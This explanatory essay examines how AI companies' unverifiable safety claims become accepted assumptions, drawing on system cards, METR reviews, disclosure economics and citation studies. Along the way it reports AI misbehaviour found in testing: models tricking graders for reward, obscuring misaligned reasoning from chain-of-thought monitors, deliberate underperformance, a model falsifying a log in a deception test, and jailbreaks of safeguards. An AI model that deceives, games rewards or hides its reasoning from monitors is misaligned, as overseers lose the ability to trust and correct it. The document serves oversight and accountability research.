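# How unpublished industry safety claims become accepted assumptions in AI safety discourse

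## What a safety claim is and what would count as evidence for it

A safety claim is an AI developer's statement about a model's training, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that bears on how dangerous the model is. Some claims come with evidence that anyone can inspect, but for many others the evidence stays inside the company, and researchers, officials and rival developers have to decide how far to rely on the claim alone.

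OpenAI made one such claim in November 2025, when it was about to release GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming jobs. METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI could cause catastrophes, was testing the model and sent OpenAI questions that mattered to its risk assessment. METR summarized OpenAI's reply as saying that there was "no direct training pressure" on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its reasoning traces. METR had not verified any of OpenAI's answers and wrote that it assumed they were true.

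An outsider who wants to check that sentence first needs some vocabulary. Models of this type write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call that text the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Developers train this habit through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a plain program, such as a set of tests that a piece of code must pass, or another AI model. Graders make mistakes, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that models may learn to trick them because a successful trick earns a high reward.

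If the grader also reads the chain of thought and penalizes reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good without otherwise changing its behavior. Anyone who later searched the traces for warning signs would find nothing. METR used an automated monitor and its own staff to search 81 transcripts (full records of each run's prompts, reasoning, actions and outputs) and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming on purpose. That result would be weak evidence if training had taught the model to keep such reasoning out of its traces, so its value depends partly on OpenAI's assurance.

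*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a useful test for statements like this one. A claim can be checked only if it specifies the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails the test because it specifies none of these. Zhao wrote the test for deployed agents, such as programs that send emails, but it also applies to claims about training.

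The version of OpenAI's assurance that METR published does not define "direct" pressure, which presumably means a grader that scores the chain of thought itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the model as built on an update to an earlier reasoning model, and it is unclear whether the assurance covers that earlier model too. This matters because, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns, a new model can partly inherit obscured reasoning from an older one whose chains of thought were used in its training. METR received more detail than it published, so it may know the answers.

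The code that computes the reward and a sample of training episodes, including whatever the grader saw in each, would settle the matter. OpenAI writes and holds all of these records. Under Zhao's decision rule, one authentic episode in which the grader penalised a candid thought would contradict the claim. Supporting it would require evidence that covers every run in scope. Members of the public have neither kind of evidence, so for them the verdict is "undecidable".

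### Four kinds of claim

OpenAI's assurance is a claim about how a model was trained. Such claims are the hardest for outsiders to check, because using the finished model reveals little about the reward that shaped it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an idea of what a real check would involve. To verify a treaty, inspectors would re-run part of the training computation and, if that was not enough, read the code. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list material that the developer holds and could open to an auditor, including training documentation, saved copies of the model from different stages and records of computing use.

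A capability claim is about what a model can do. The evidence for it is a structured test, called an evaluation, together with an account of the elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability. The account matters as much as the score, because a claim that a model cannot do something is only as strong as the attempt to make it succeed. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes. When METR ran the model in OpenAI's Codex software instead of its usual set-up, the estimate fell below an hour, on a comparable though not identical set of tasks. A tester who had tried only the Codex set-up would have reported a much weaker model. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on what the model might do with other prompts, further training or longer runs.

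The format of a test can mislead in the same way. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined a virology test that OpenAI gave to two of its models, o1 and the newer o3. Each question asked for a single correct answer, and both models scored 59%, so the newer model appeared no better. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues also compared the chemical and biological testing in three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were among the most detailed of their time. None gave full details of elicitation or included an example question.

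Outsiders can check these claims more easily than training claims because they can run a public benchmark on a public model. But the developer keeps the private test questions and the model versions with few safety measures. Testers need those versions because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may score the same as one that does not know the answer.

Behaviour claims concern what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as how often it deceives its users. The natural evidence is transcripts, along with the prompts and how they were chosen, because different prompts can change a result several-fold. Apollo Research, another outside tester, put GPT-5's reasoning model in a scenario that pressed it to falsify a log. The model took the deceptive action in 3.4% of runs when given a mild goal, and in 20.7% when the prompt described the goal as the sole measure of success.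 Readers who haven't seen the prompts can therefore learn little from the percentage alone.

Testers can produce their own transcripts, but the developer decides whether they see the model's reasoning, and only the developer has the record of ordinary use. Even a complete set of transcripts could not establish that a model has no hidden objective. As Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, behavioural tests can establish that a capability is present, but a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. For claims of absence, Seth and Sankarapu also want evidence from the model's internal computations, which requires access that independent testers rarely get.

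Safeguard claims concern measures meant to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its answers. Anthropic made one when it released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. It released the same model without those safeguards to a small number of trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5. The evidence for a safeguard claim comes from attack results, which should show who tried to get past the safeguards, how skilled they were, how long they tried, and how often they succeeded. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning model kept its answers within policy in at least 99.5% of cases when attacked with known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model out of refusing. This figure does not measure how well the model would resist new jailbreaks.

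Outsiders can attack a public product, but they cannot see whether its filters are on everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such lapse, which was detectable only from Anthropic's own logs.

### Four grades of evidence status

How far an outsider can check a claim is a separate matter from what the claim is about. Four grades cover the range.

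- Data published: anyone can inspect the material and redo the analysis. In 2024 Anthropic compared its Claude 3 Opus with old scores for OpenAI's GPT-4, and noted that Microsoft researchers had reported higher ones. Better prompts were a possible explanation. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, read Microsoft's source code and found no special prompting at all. Microsoft had simply tested a newer version of GPT-4.
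- Summary published: the developer gives results without the material behind them. OpenAI reported that a monitor reading chains of thought flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning model, in conversations representative of real use. It added the monitor's accuracy on an internal dataset (81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases) but did not release the conversations.
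- Evidence shown only to a reviewer: an outside body sees the material and the public sees its opinion. Anthropic shared an unredacted report on the sabotage risks of its model Claude Opus 4.6 with METR (2026), which then published a review.
- Claim merely asserted: the developer makes the statement and nobody outside sees evidence that would settle it. OpenAI's assurance about training pressure belongs here, and so does the same assurance about GPT-5, which OpenAI had given METR a few months earlier.

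A single document often mixes grades of evidence. A system card, also called a model card or model report, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI published the exact grading prompts for one of its factual accuracy tests but gave only rates for deception. It also summarised an internal report on biological safeguards, withholding the remaining details because it judged them unsuitable for publication, partly because attackers could use them.

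The third grade depends on two legal and editorial tools. The first is the confidentiality agreement, which lets a reviewer see material on condition of not passing it on. METR worked under one in November 2025, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its text. METR understood informally that this review was only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result. It told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information.

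In its *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic says it redacted text that would help people misuse the model, or that would expose commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify doing so. These are reasonable grounds, and a developer that cites them can still support a claim with more than assertion. Anthropic showed the redacted text to an internal team, promised it to some outside reviewers, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, recommends that a developer give sensitive details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the model report. What reviewers receive varies a good deal. For an earlier Anthropic report, METR had internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees,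 but the answers and interviews are still the company's own statements, in more detail.

### True, sincere and unpublished

The four grades don't measure whether a claim is true. Even if OpenAI told METR exactly what happened in training, the claim would still rest on assertion. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" when an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or when the evidence does not support the inference drawn from it. They add that a fragile claim may well be true and useful.

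A developer's sincerity is also weak evidence that its claim is true. Redwood Research described how Anthropic had repeatedly trained against its models' chains of thought by accident, so a developer can describe its practice in good faith and be wrong. Chan, writing about benchmark scores, doubted that exaggeration usually involves deliberate deception, because measuring a model is hard even for the people who built it. Chan also found that companies' narrow, specific claims were almost always correct. The problem that matters for AI safety is therefore wider than lying, because outsiders can use even a sincere claim with more confidence than their evidence for it supports.

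Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* gives a rough measure of how often the evidence is thin by rating 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and 24 reports from the HELM benchmarking project. About 38% of all claims had good support, compared with 26.3% of safety claims, the lowest share of any type. Another 28.1% of safety claims had no support. The sample extends far beyond the few frontier companies, so the percentages do not apply directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

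### Where the claims circulate

Most safety claims first appear on a company's blog or in a system card. They then spread to research papers, often posted on the preprint server arXiv before journal review, and to podcasts, newsletters and online forums. Much of the close reading happens in these informal outlets. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued in June 2025 that developers usually fail to explain why their test results indicate safety. Newsletter writers also examine system cards at length, as in thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, on the card for an Anthropic model that the company at first withheld from public use.

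Legislators have begun to ask for the records behind safety claims. In August 2026, US congressman Greg Casar led a demand for information from Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office listed questions the company had not fully answered, including which models and what period the runs covered, what prompts the models had received, and what their reasoning traces showed.

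## What outsiders cannot see, and why companies' silence is rarely read as bad news

Casar's office had to ask Anthropic for prompts and reasoning traces because nobody else had them. AI companies alone hold most of the records that would settle safety claims. The six most important kinds are the code that computes rewards in training, the training data, the amount of computing power used in training, the model's raw reasoning, unreleased models, and the tests that went badly.

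### What only the developer holds

Without the reward code, outsiders cannot check claims about training, such as the assurance that OpenAI gave METR.

A model's high test score may reflect memory more than skill if its training data contained the test's questions or close copies of them. A developer may also claim to have removed dangerous material from the data, but no one can check how thoroughly without seeing the data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

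The computing power used to train a model, or compute, gives a rough forecast of its ability. Without that figure, outsiders find it hard to check a claim that a new model is only a modest advance. Figures on how a company divides its compute would also help them check its promises about safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that share. OpenAI had published no figures that would have let outsiders check.

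A model's raw chain of thought matters for claims about its behaviour because it may reveal that the model behaved well in a test after recognising that it was being tested. A summary can leave this out. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw text.

Claims about a released model can establish only so much, because companies also use models they haven't released. Staff often use a new model for some time before the public gets it, and during that time it may already be writing code or running experiments inside the company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies, only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to internal use. OpenAI said that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A company can therefore truthfully say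 a model was tested before release even if thousands of employees were using it before outside testing was finished.

Unpublished test failures are the hardest gap for outsiders to notice. Suppose a model has a dangerous tendency, and each of ten independent tests has a one-in-five chance of missing it. There is about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one test misses it, giving the developer a reassuring result to publish. Selecting results this way need not be deliberate, since a team may sincerely decide that an alarming test was flawed. Readers could allow for the selection if they knew how many tests the developer had run, but system cards seldom list them all.

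### Why silence ought to be bad news

Buyers can protect themselves against a seller who knows more than they do by assuming the worst about anything the seller will not show. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out what happens when buyers do this, Grossman in a paper on warranties and product quality. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that hidden data are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

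Suppose that product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that any seller can prove its product's quality for free, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 50, so every seller above 50 would do better by proving its quality. The silent products would then range from 0 to 50 and buyers would pay only 25 for them, giving every seller above 25 a reason to do the same. This repeats at 12.5, then at 6.25, and so on, until only the seller with a quality of 0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling.

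Unravelling stops early if disclosure costs something, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Let proof cost the seller 10, and let *t* be the quality below which sellers stay silent. Buyers pay *t*/2 for a silent product, because that is the average of everything between 0 and *t*. A seller exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two choices, so:

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20.

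All sellers below 20 stay silent, and buyers pay 10 for their products. In this example, the threshold is twice the cost of proof, and the average quality of the silent products equals that cost. If proof cost 40, everyone below 80 would stay silent, and their average would be 40, which is not much worse than the average for all products. If it cost 50 or more, nobody would disclose. So the more it would cost a company to speak, the less a reader should infer from its silence.

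In 1985, Ronald Dye identified another obstacle, which is that readers may not know whether the seller has any evidence. They then can't distinguish a silent seller with bad results from one that never ran a test. Suppose disclosure is again free, and half of all sellers have evidence of their product's quality while the rest have none and cannot prove that they have none. Sellers with evidence will stay silent whenever their quality is below about 41, because the untested products, which average 50, raise the price buyers will pay when a seller discloses nothing. Even if 90% of sellers have evidence, those whose evidence shows quality below about 24 will stay silent.

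A reader who finds no result for a dangerous ability in an AI company's system card usually cannot tell whether the test went badly or never took place. The Future of Life Institute reports the same problem with the grades it gives companies. Because companies control what they disclose, one with poor practices can look much like one that has good practices but doesn't disclose them.

The theory also assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders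 judged receivers' credulity accurately, and those who expected more of it withheld more.

In the numerical example, if half of all buyers assume that a silent product is average and the other half reason correctly, a seller who can prove its quality for free will still stay silent whenever that quality is below 33. Laboratory games are very different from AI policy, where some readers are experts who study system cards professionally. But even experts lack the repeated feedback that might correct them, because they seldom find out what a company left out. A column about the experiments, published on the economics website VoxEU, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand silence.

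Silence is also harder to recognise from AI companies than from Milgrom's salesman. The salesman cannot lie, because a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law keeps his reports honest. When an AI company says its model is safe but publishes no evidence, readers cannot check the claim. A company with bad results could make the same statement as one with good results, so a fully skeptical reader would give it no more weight than silence. Most readers give it more, and so may not notice that the evidence is missing.

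### How much companies leave out

Wan and colleagues' index is the broadest measure of the gap. The average score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023, when the index began. The score fell partly because the index changed. The 2025 edition kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged, introduced 55 new ones and made several others stricter. It also added companies that had never taken part, including xAI, which scored 14. Only 7 companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, and companies that do so tend to score higher. But a few companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

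The pattern within the scores matters more for safety claims than the average. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM made such a test repeatable. Three published evidence that their safeguards work, but outsiders can't reproduce any of it. Wan and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that good capability scores help sell a model, while publishing a risk may later help someone sue.

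Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top. If their customers were as skeptical as Milgrom's buyer, each company would gain by disclosing a little more than its rivals, and the whole group would move up. IBM scored 95, so near-complete disclosure is at least possible for a commercial developer. But IBM put the full cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and rivals presumably have less to learn from a model of that size than from OpenAI's or Anthropic's best.

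Published test results are of little use if readers cannot tell what they mean. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, made this complaint in June 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, implying that they could not yet do so. It reported four biology tests of o3. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated. OpenAI did not explain why it concluded from these results that o3 could not yet give novices this help, or which results would have changed its conclusion.

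Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous abilities in Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying that the model did not consistently get people through the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. The only numbers it gave were scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its thresholds for biological weapons but explained little about what the thresholds meant or which tests were decisive. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. The comparison proves little because Anthropic had not ruled out dangerous abilities in Opus 4.

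Stein-Perlman also found signs that weak elicitation leads companies to underestimate their models. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic recorded a score of 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic warned that the two scores were not directly comparable but did not explain the difference. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow for several attempts at each task. Meta concluded from low scores that its models posed little danger as hacking tools. When other researchers repeated the work with better elicitation, performance on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%.

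Stein-Perlman describes these elicitation examples as cherry-picked, because too little is public for a systematic study, and accepts that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta's conclusion was right even though its evidence did not support it. Later events supported the criticism of the biology reports more than the companies' position. Within about three months of the review, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in stating that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, and all four now relied on safeguards to argue that those models were safe.

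The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index examined companies' promises about future conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026, using a scale where an A is 4.0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Those three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line, and some had made pausing conditional on what competitors do. At Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the reviewers found that leaders' reassuring public statements did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The Institute concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice.

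The grades are expert opinions, and the Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so a more sympathetic panel might have given higher grades. The Institute also cannot verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true, so a good grade from any panel would depend partly on the company's own claims. Reviewers disagreed about how to judge companies that had disclosed almost nothing about how they govern themselves. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies still received an F in that domain, so the panel as a whole did count missing evidence against them.

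### Late reports and lone statistics

Sometimes the evidence comes after the public has started to rely on the claim. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, Google told journalists that it had tested the model for safety but had not published a card because the release was experimental. That label did little to limit access, since Google opened the model to free users within days. The first card was sparse. The results of the tests for dangerous abilities, including the six multiple-choice scores that Stein-Perlman later criticised, came only in a fuller card later in April. Until then, outsiders who wanted to know whether the model could help make a weapon had little more than Google's statement that it had tested the model.

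Sometimes a company publishes a number but withholds the data needed to interpret it. On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" connected with ChatGPT and would therefore relax some restrictions, including those on erotica for adults. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers 65 to 80% less often in such conversations.

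Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, objected in a *New York Times* essay the next day that the company had given no rates for earlier months. Altman's statement was about a change, which a single week's rate cannot show. The 0.15% rate could have been down from 0.3%, which would give the statement some support, or up from 0.1%, which would mean the problem was growing. Adler asked OpenAI to prove its claim and to publish such figures regularly, as some social media companies do. The improvement in the model's answers is relevant evidence, but OpenAI measured it by grading conversations that outsiders cannot read.

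### The companies' reasons

Companies give reasons for withholding evidence. OpenAI cited competition and safety in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) when it declined to describe the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. It also gave competition as one reason for hiding o1's raw reasoning, which rivals could have used to train their own models. The obvious reason for withholding user conversations is privacy. Each reason is sound for some of the six gaps and weak for others.

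| What the developer withholds | The best reason for withholding it | What that reason does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Competition: the code is expensive to develop and easy to copy | A precise description of what the grader could read |
| Training data | Competition, and privacy where the data include users' conversations | How far the data overlap with published tests |
| Training compute | Competition: the figure reveals costs and strategy | The share of compute that goes to safety work |
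| Raw reasoning | Competition, and privacy where it comes from users' conversations | Reasoning from the company's own safety tests, shown to an auditor |
| Unreleased models | Competition: rivals would learn what is coming | Whether staff already use a model that no outsider has tested |
| Failed tests | Misuse: a successful attack could serve as instructions | The number of tests, and which ones the company left out |

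Of the possible reasons for companies' silence, competition applies most widely. A company that published its reward code would bear all of the disadvantage while its rivals took much of the benefit. The worked example suggests that good and bad developers alike will stay silent when disclosure is that harmful to them, so readers can infer little from the absence of reward code. Competition is a much weaker reason for withholding small facts. OpenAI would have given rivals almost nothing by stating which biology result would have changed its mind. Publishing a threshold does make it awkward for a company to release a model that crosses it, but that is the purpose of having a threshold.

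The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold laboratory protocols, working attacks and some test questions, but it has little to do with compute or the number of tests a company ran. Companies can also overestimate how much they need to keep secret for security. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies in their index described how they protect their models from theft, and they judge that this level of detail reduces security little or not at all. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

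Privacy justifies keeping users' conversations secret, especially when those users are in distress, but not withholding aggregate figures. OpenAI could have published earlier months' rates without exposing anyone, and Anthropic has published findings from a million consumer conversations. Privacy is also irrelevant to most safety tests, because the "user" is a script or a paid tester.

Wan and colleagues add two motives for secrecy that companies have less reason to advertise. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and a company that publishes a risk may increase its liability if the harm occurs. These legal risks are real and help explain why there is so little unravelling, but such secrecy protects the company rather than the public. Some of the companies that declined to take part in the index gave more ordinary reasons. One said it was too busy, and another said it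 did not consider itself an AI developer.

### When a company's word is enough

Outsiders can reasonably believe some claims they cannot check. A person who insisted on checking everything would end up with fewer beliefs, and often worse ones. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that if an expert has good reasons for a belief, and a layperson has good reasons to think so, then the layperson also has good reasons for the belief, even without having seen the expert's evidence or being able to understand it. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have established the result alone.

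The argument is persuasive for AI because nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its training runs, and its engineers know more about them than any critic does. Chan found that companies' narrow, specific claims were almost always correct, which suggests that people who disbelieved companies as a rule would reject a good deal of accurate information.

But Hardwig's layperson needs good reasons to trust the expert. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argues that these must be reasons to believe the expert is truthful, competent, careful in the work at hand, and aware of the limits of their own knowledge. Scientists have some grounds for assuming this about one another, since a rival may repeat the experiment and fraud can end a career. The grounds for trusting an AI company vary from claim to claim. Users may find out within days if it exaggerates what a public model can do, but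 if it misdescribes a training reward, even in good faith, the error may never come to light. The company also profits from being believed, which is less often true of a physicist's colleagues.

This test gives different results for OpenAI's two statements about mental health. The company was well placed to estimate how many users showed signs of crisis, and it had little to gain by announcing that more than a million people a week might be discussing suicide with its product. An outsider can reasonably accept that figure as a rough estimate. Altman's earlier statement that the company had mitigated the problem was vaguer, and he used it to justify a commercial decision. OpenAI could easily have supported it by publishing a few months of past rates, so readers had good reason to take the company's silence as bad news.

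## How repetition turns a company's statement into an accepted fact

Readers can start with a company's own document to find out what it left out, but most people read or hear a shortened version of a safety claim in a newsletter, research paper or conversation. If that version omits the company's doubts or doesn't name the company at all, the next reader has less reason to ask where the evidence is.

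### From a hedged statement to a premise

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview considers whether AI was speeding up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached this threshold, because the model's unusually large gains in ability had other causes, but it held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. Outsiders can hardly check the claim, since the records that would explain the gains are inside the company.

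In *Laboratory Life* (1979), the sociologists Latour and Woolgar sorted scientists' statements into five types, from open speculation (type 1) to facts so familiar that nobody mentions them (type 5). A claim moves up the scale as people drop the words that qualify it. The book drew on about two years Latour spent in a laboratory at the Salk Institute, where Roger Guillemin's team studied brain hormones.

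The table takes Anthropic's claim through five steps. Only the first row reflects a real document, and the other four are invented.

| Step | What a reader sees | Latour and Woolgar's type |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged statement | Anthropic concludes, with less confidence than before, that the model is below the threshold. | Type 2: a tentative claim, with remarks on the strength of the evidence |
| Summary that drops the hedge | "Anthropic found that the model is below the threshold." | Type 3: a claim with its source attached |
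| Citation to the summary | "The model is below the threshold", with a reference to a newsletter | Type 3 again, with a different source attached |
| Use as a premise | "Because today's models do not greatly speed up AI research, regulators have time to consult." The newsletter is in a footnote. | Type 4: a plain assertion, as in a textbook |
| Use with no source | A timetable for new rules that allows several years and never raises the question | Type 5: a fact that nobody needs to state |

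The summary leaves out Anthropic's doubt, and because the citation is to the newsletter, readers can't tell from it that Anthropic was judging its own model. The premise then applies a finding about one model in one month to all of "today's models". Once the claim influences a timetable that doesn't state it, a reader has nothing to look up. Some claims start even further from accepted fact, for example as an employee's guess on a podcast.

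Scientists routinely drop qualifications, usually with good reason. Guillemin's team and a rival laboratory both worked out the chemical structure of a hormone called TRF, and other researchers then used the hormone in their experiments without reopening the question. This was safe because competitors had done the chemistry and anyone could test the synthetic hormone. A company's safety claim can become just as widely accepted when nobody outside the company has repeated the work. A critic can reopen the question by restoring the words "Anthropic concluded" and asking what evidence supports the conclusion.

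### Counting one source five times

Repetition can also make readers more confident than the evidence allows, and a short calculation shows how large the error can be. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. Suppose a company would make a certain statement 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 3, so a reader who began at even odds should move to:

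1 × 3 = 3, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

Five people now repeat the statement in posts, having read only the company's document. A reader who sees the five posts and treats them as independent evidence multiplies by 3 five times:

1 × 3⁵ = 243, or 243 to 1, which is a probability of 99.6%.

The correct figure is still 75%. The five people would have written the same posts whether the claim was true or false, so the posts add no evidence beyond the company's statement. If one of them had also done an independent check with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds would rise to 6 to 1, or 86%.

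A reader who is 99.6% sure of such claims expects one in 244 to be false, but one in four will be. Initial scepticism gives little protection. A reader who first thought the claim 10% likely to be true should move to 25%, but the same mistake would take them to 96%.

### What citation studies found in medicine

Readers mistake a company's statement for an established fact when copies of it look like separate sources. No published study appears to map citations to AI companies' documents, so it is unknown how often this happens with safety claims. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers have followed individual claims through hundreds of papers.

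Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined a claim about a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis. The claim was that β-amyloid, a protein known for its part in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg searched the PubMed database for every English-language paper that addressed the claim up to October 2007 and found 242, linked by 675 citations. Greenberg marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and a colleague checked the extracted text for 17% of the papers.

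Only ten of these papers contained the relevant experimental data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. The other seven had at most five affected fibres each, in samples that typically contain thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, a pattern Greenberg calls citation bias. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so researchers were apparently avoiding the findings rather than the people who reported them.

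The claim spread mostly through papers that had no data on it, a process Greenberg calls amplification. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636. Citation paths, which are chains that lead from one paper to another through their references, rose 777-fold, to 220,553. Critical citations reached 21, and critical paths reached 28. Four review articles by a single research group lay on 95% of all paths. A reader who followed the references would have found many papers that agreed with one another, most of which led back to the same few experiments.

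Greenberg also found facts that citation alone had created, which he classes as "invention". One early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it as stating outright that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations supporting this claim about timing, nine were to papers that did not discuss timing. Three reviews cited another study as support for the main claim, although its researchers had found no trace of the protein or its precursor in three of their five patients. Some researchers listed conference abstracts as if they were full papers. Greenberg then obtained nine successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found bias or invention in eight.

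In a simulation, Greenberg changed the supportive statements so that they also acknowledged the critical data available at the time. By a standard network measure, five of the six neglected papers then became as authoritative as the ones researchers had actually relied on. The study did not test whether the claim about β-amyloid was true. Because it covers a single claim from Greenberg's own specialty, it shows how far citation can distort the evidence but not how often it does.

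A five-sentence letter about opioid painkillers is a simpler example. Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 1980. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients "despite widespread use of narcotic drugs in hospitals".

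*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) identified 608 later citations of Porter and Jick's letter, and two reviewers independently judged how each one described it. Of the citing articles, 439 (72%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the patients it described were in hospital. Eleven other letters that the journal printed at about the same time received a median of 11 citations.

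Porter and Jick's conclusion may have been right for hospital patients, although David Juurlink, one of Leung's co-authors, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases. Later citations left out the hospital setting. By then, doctors were prescribing opioids for chronic pain to people living at home, whom Porter and Jick had not studied. One author even wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

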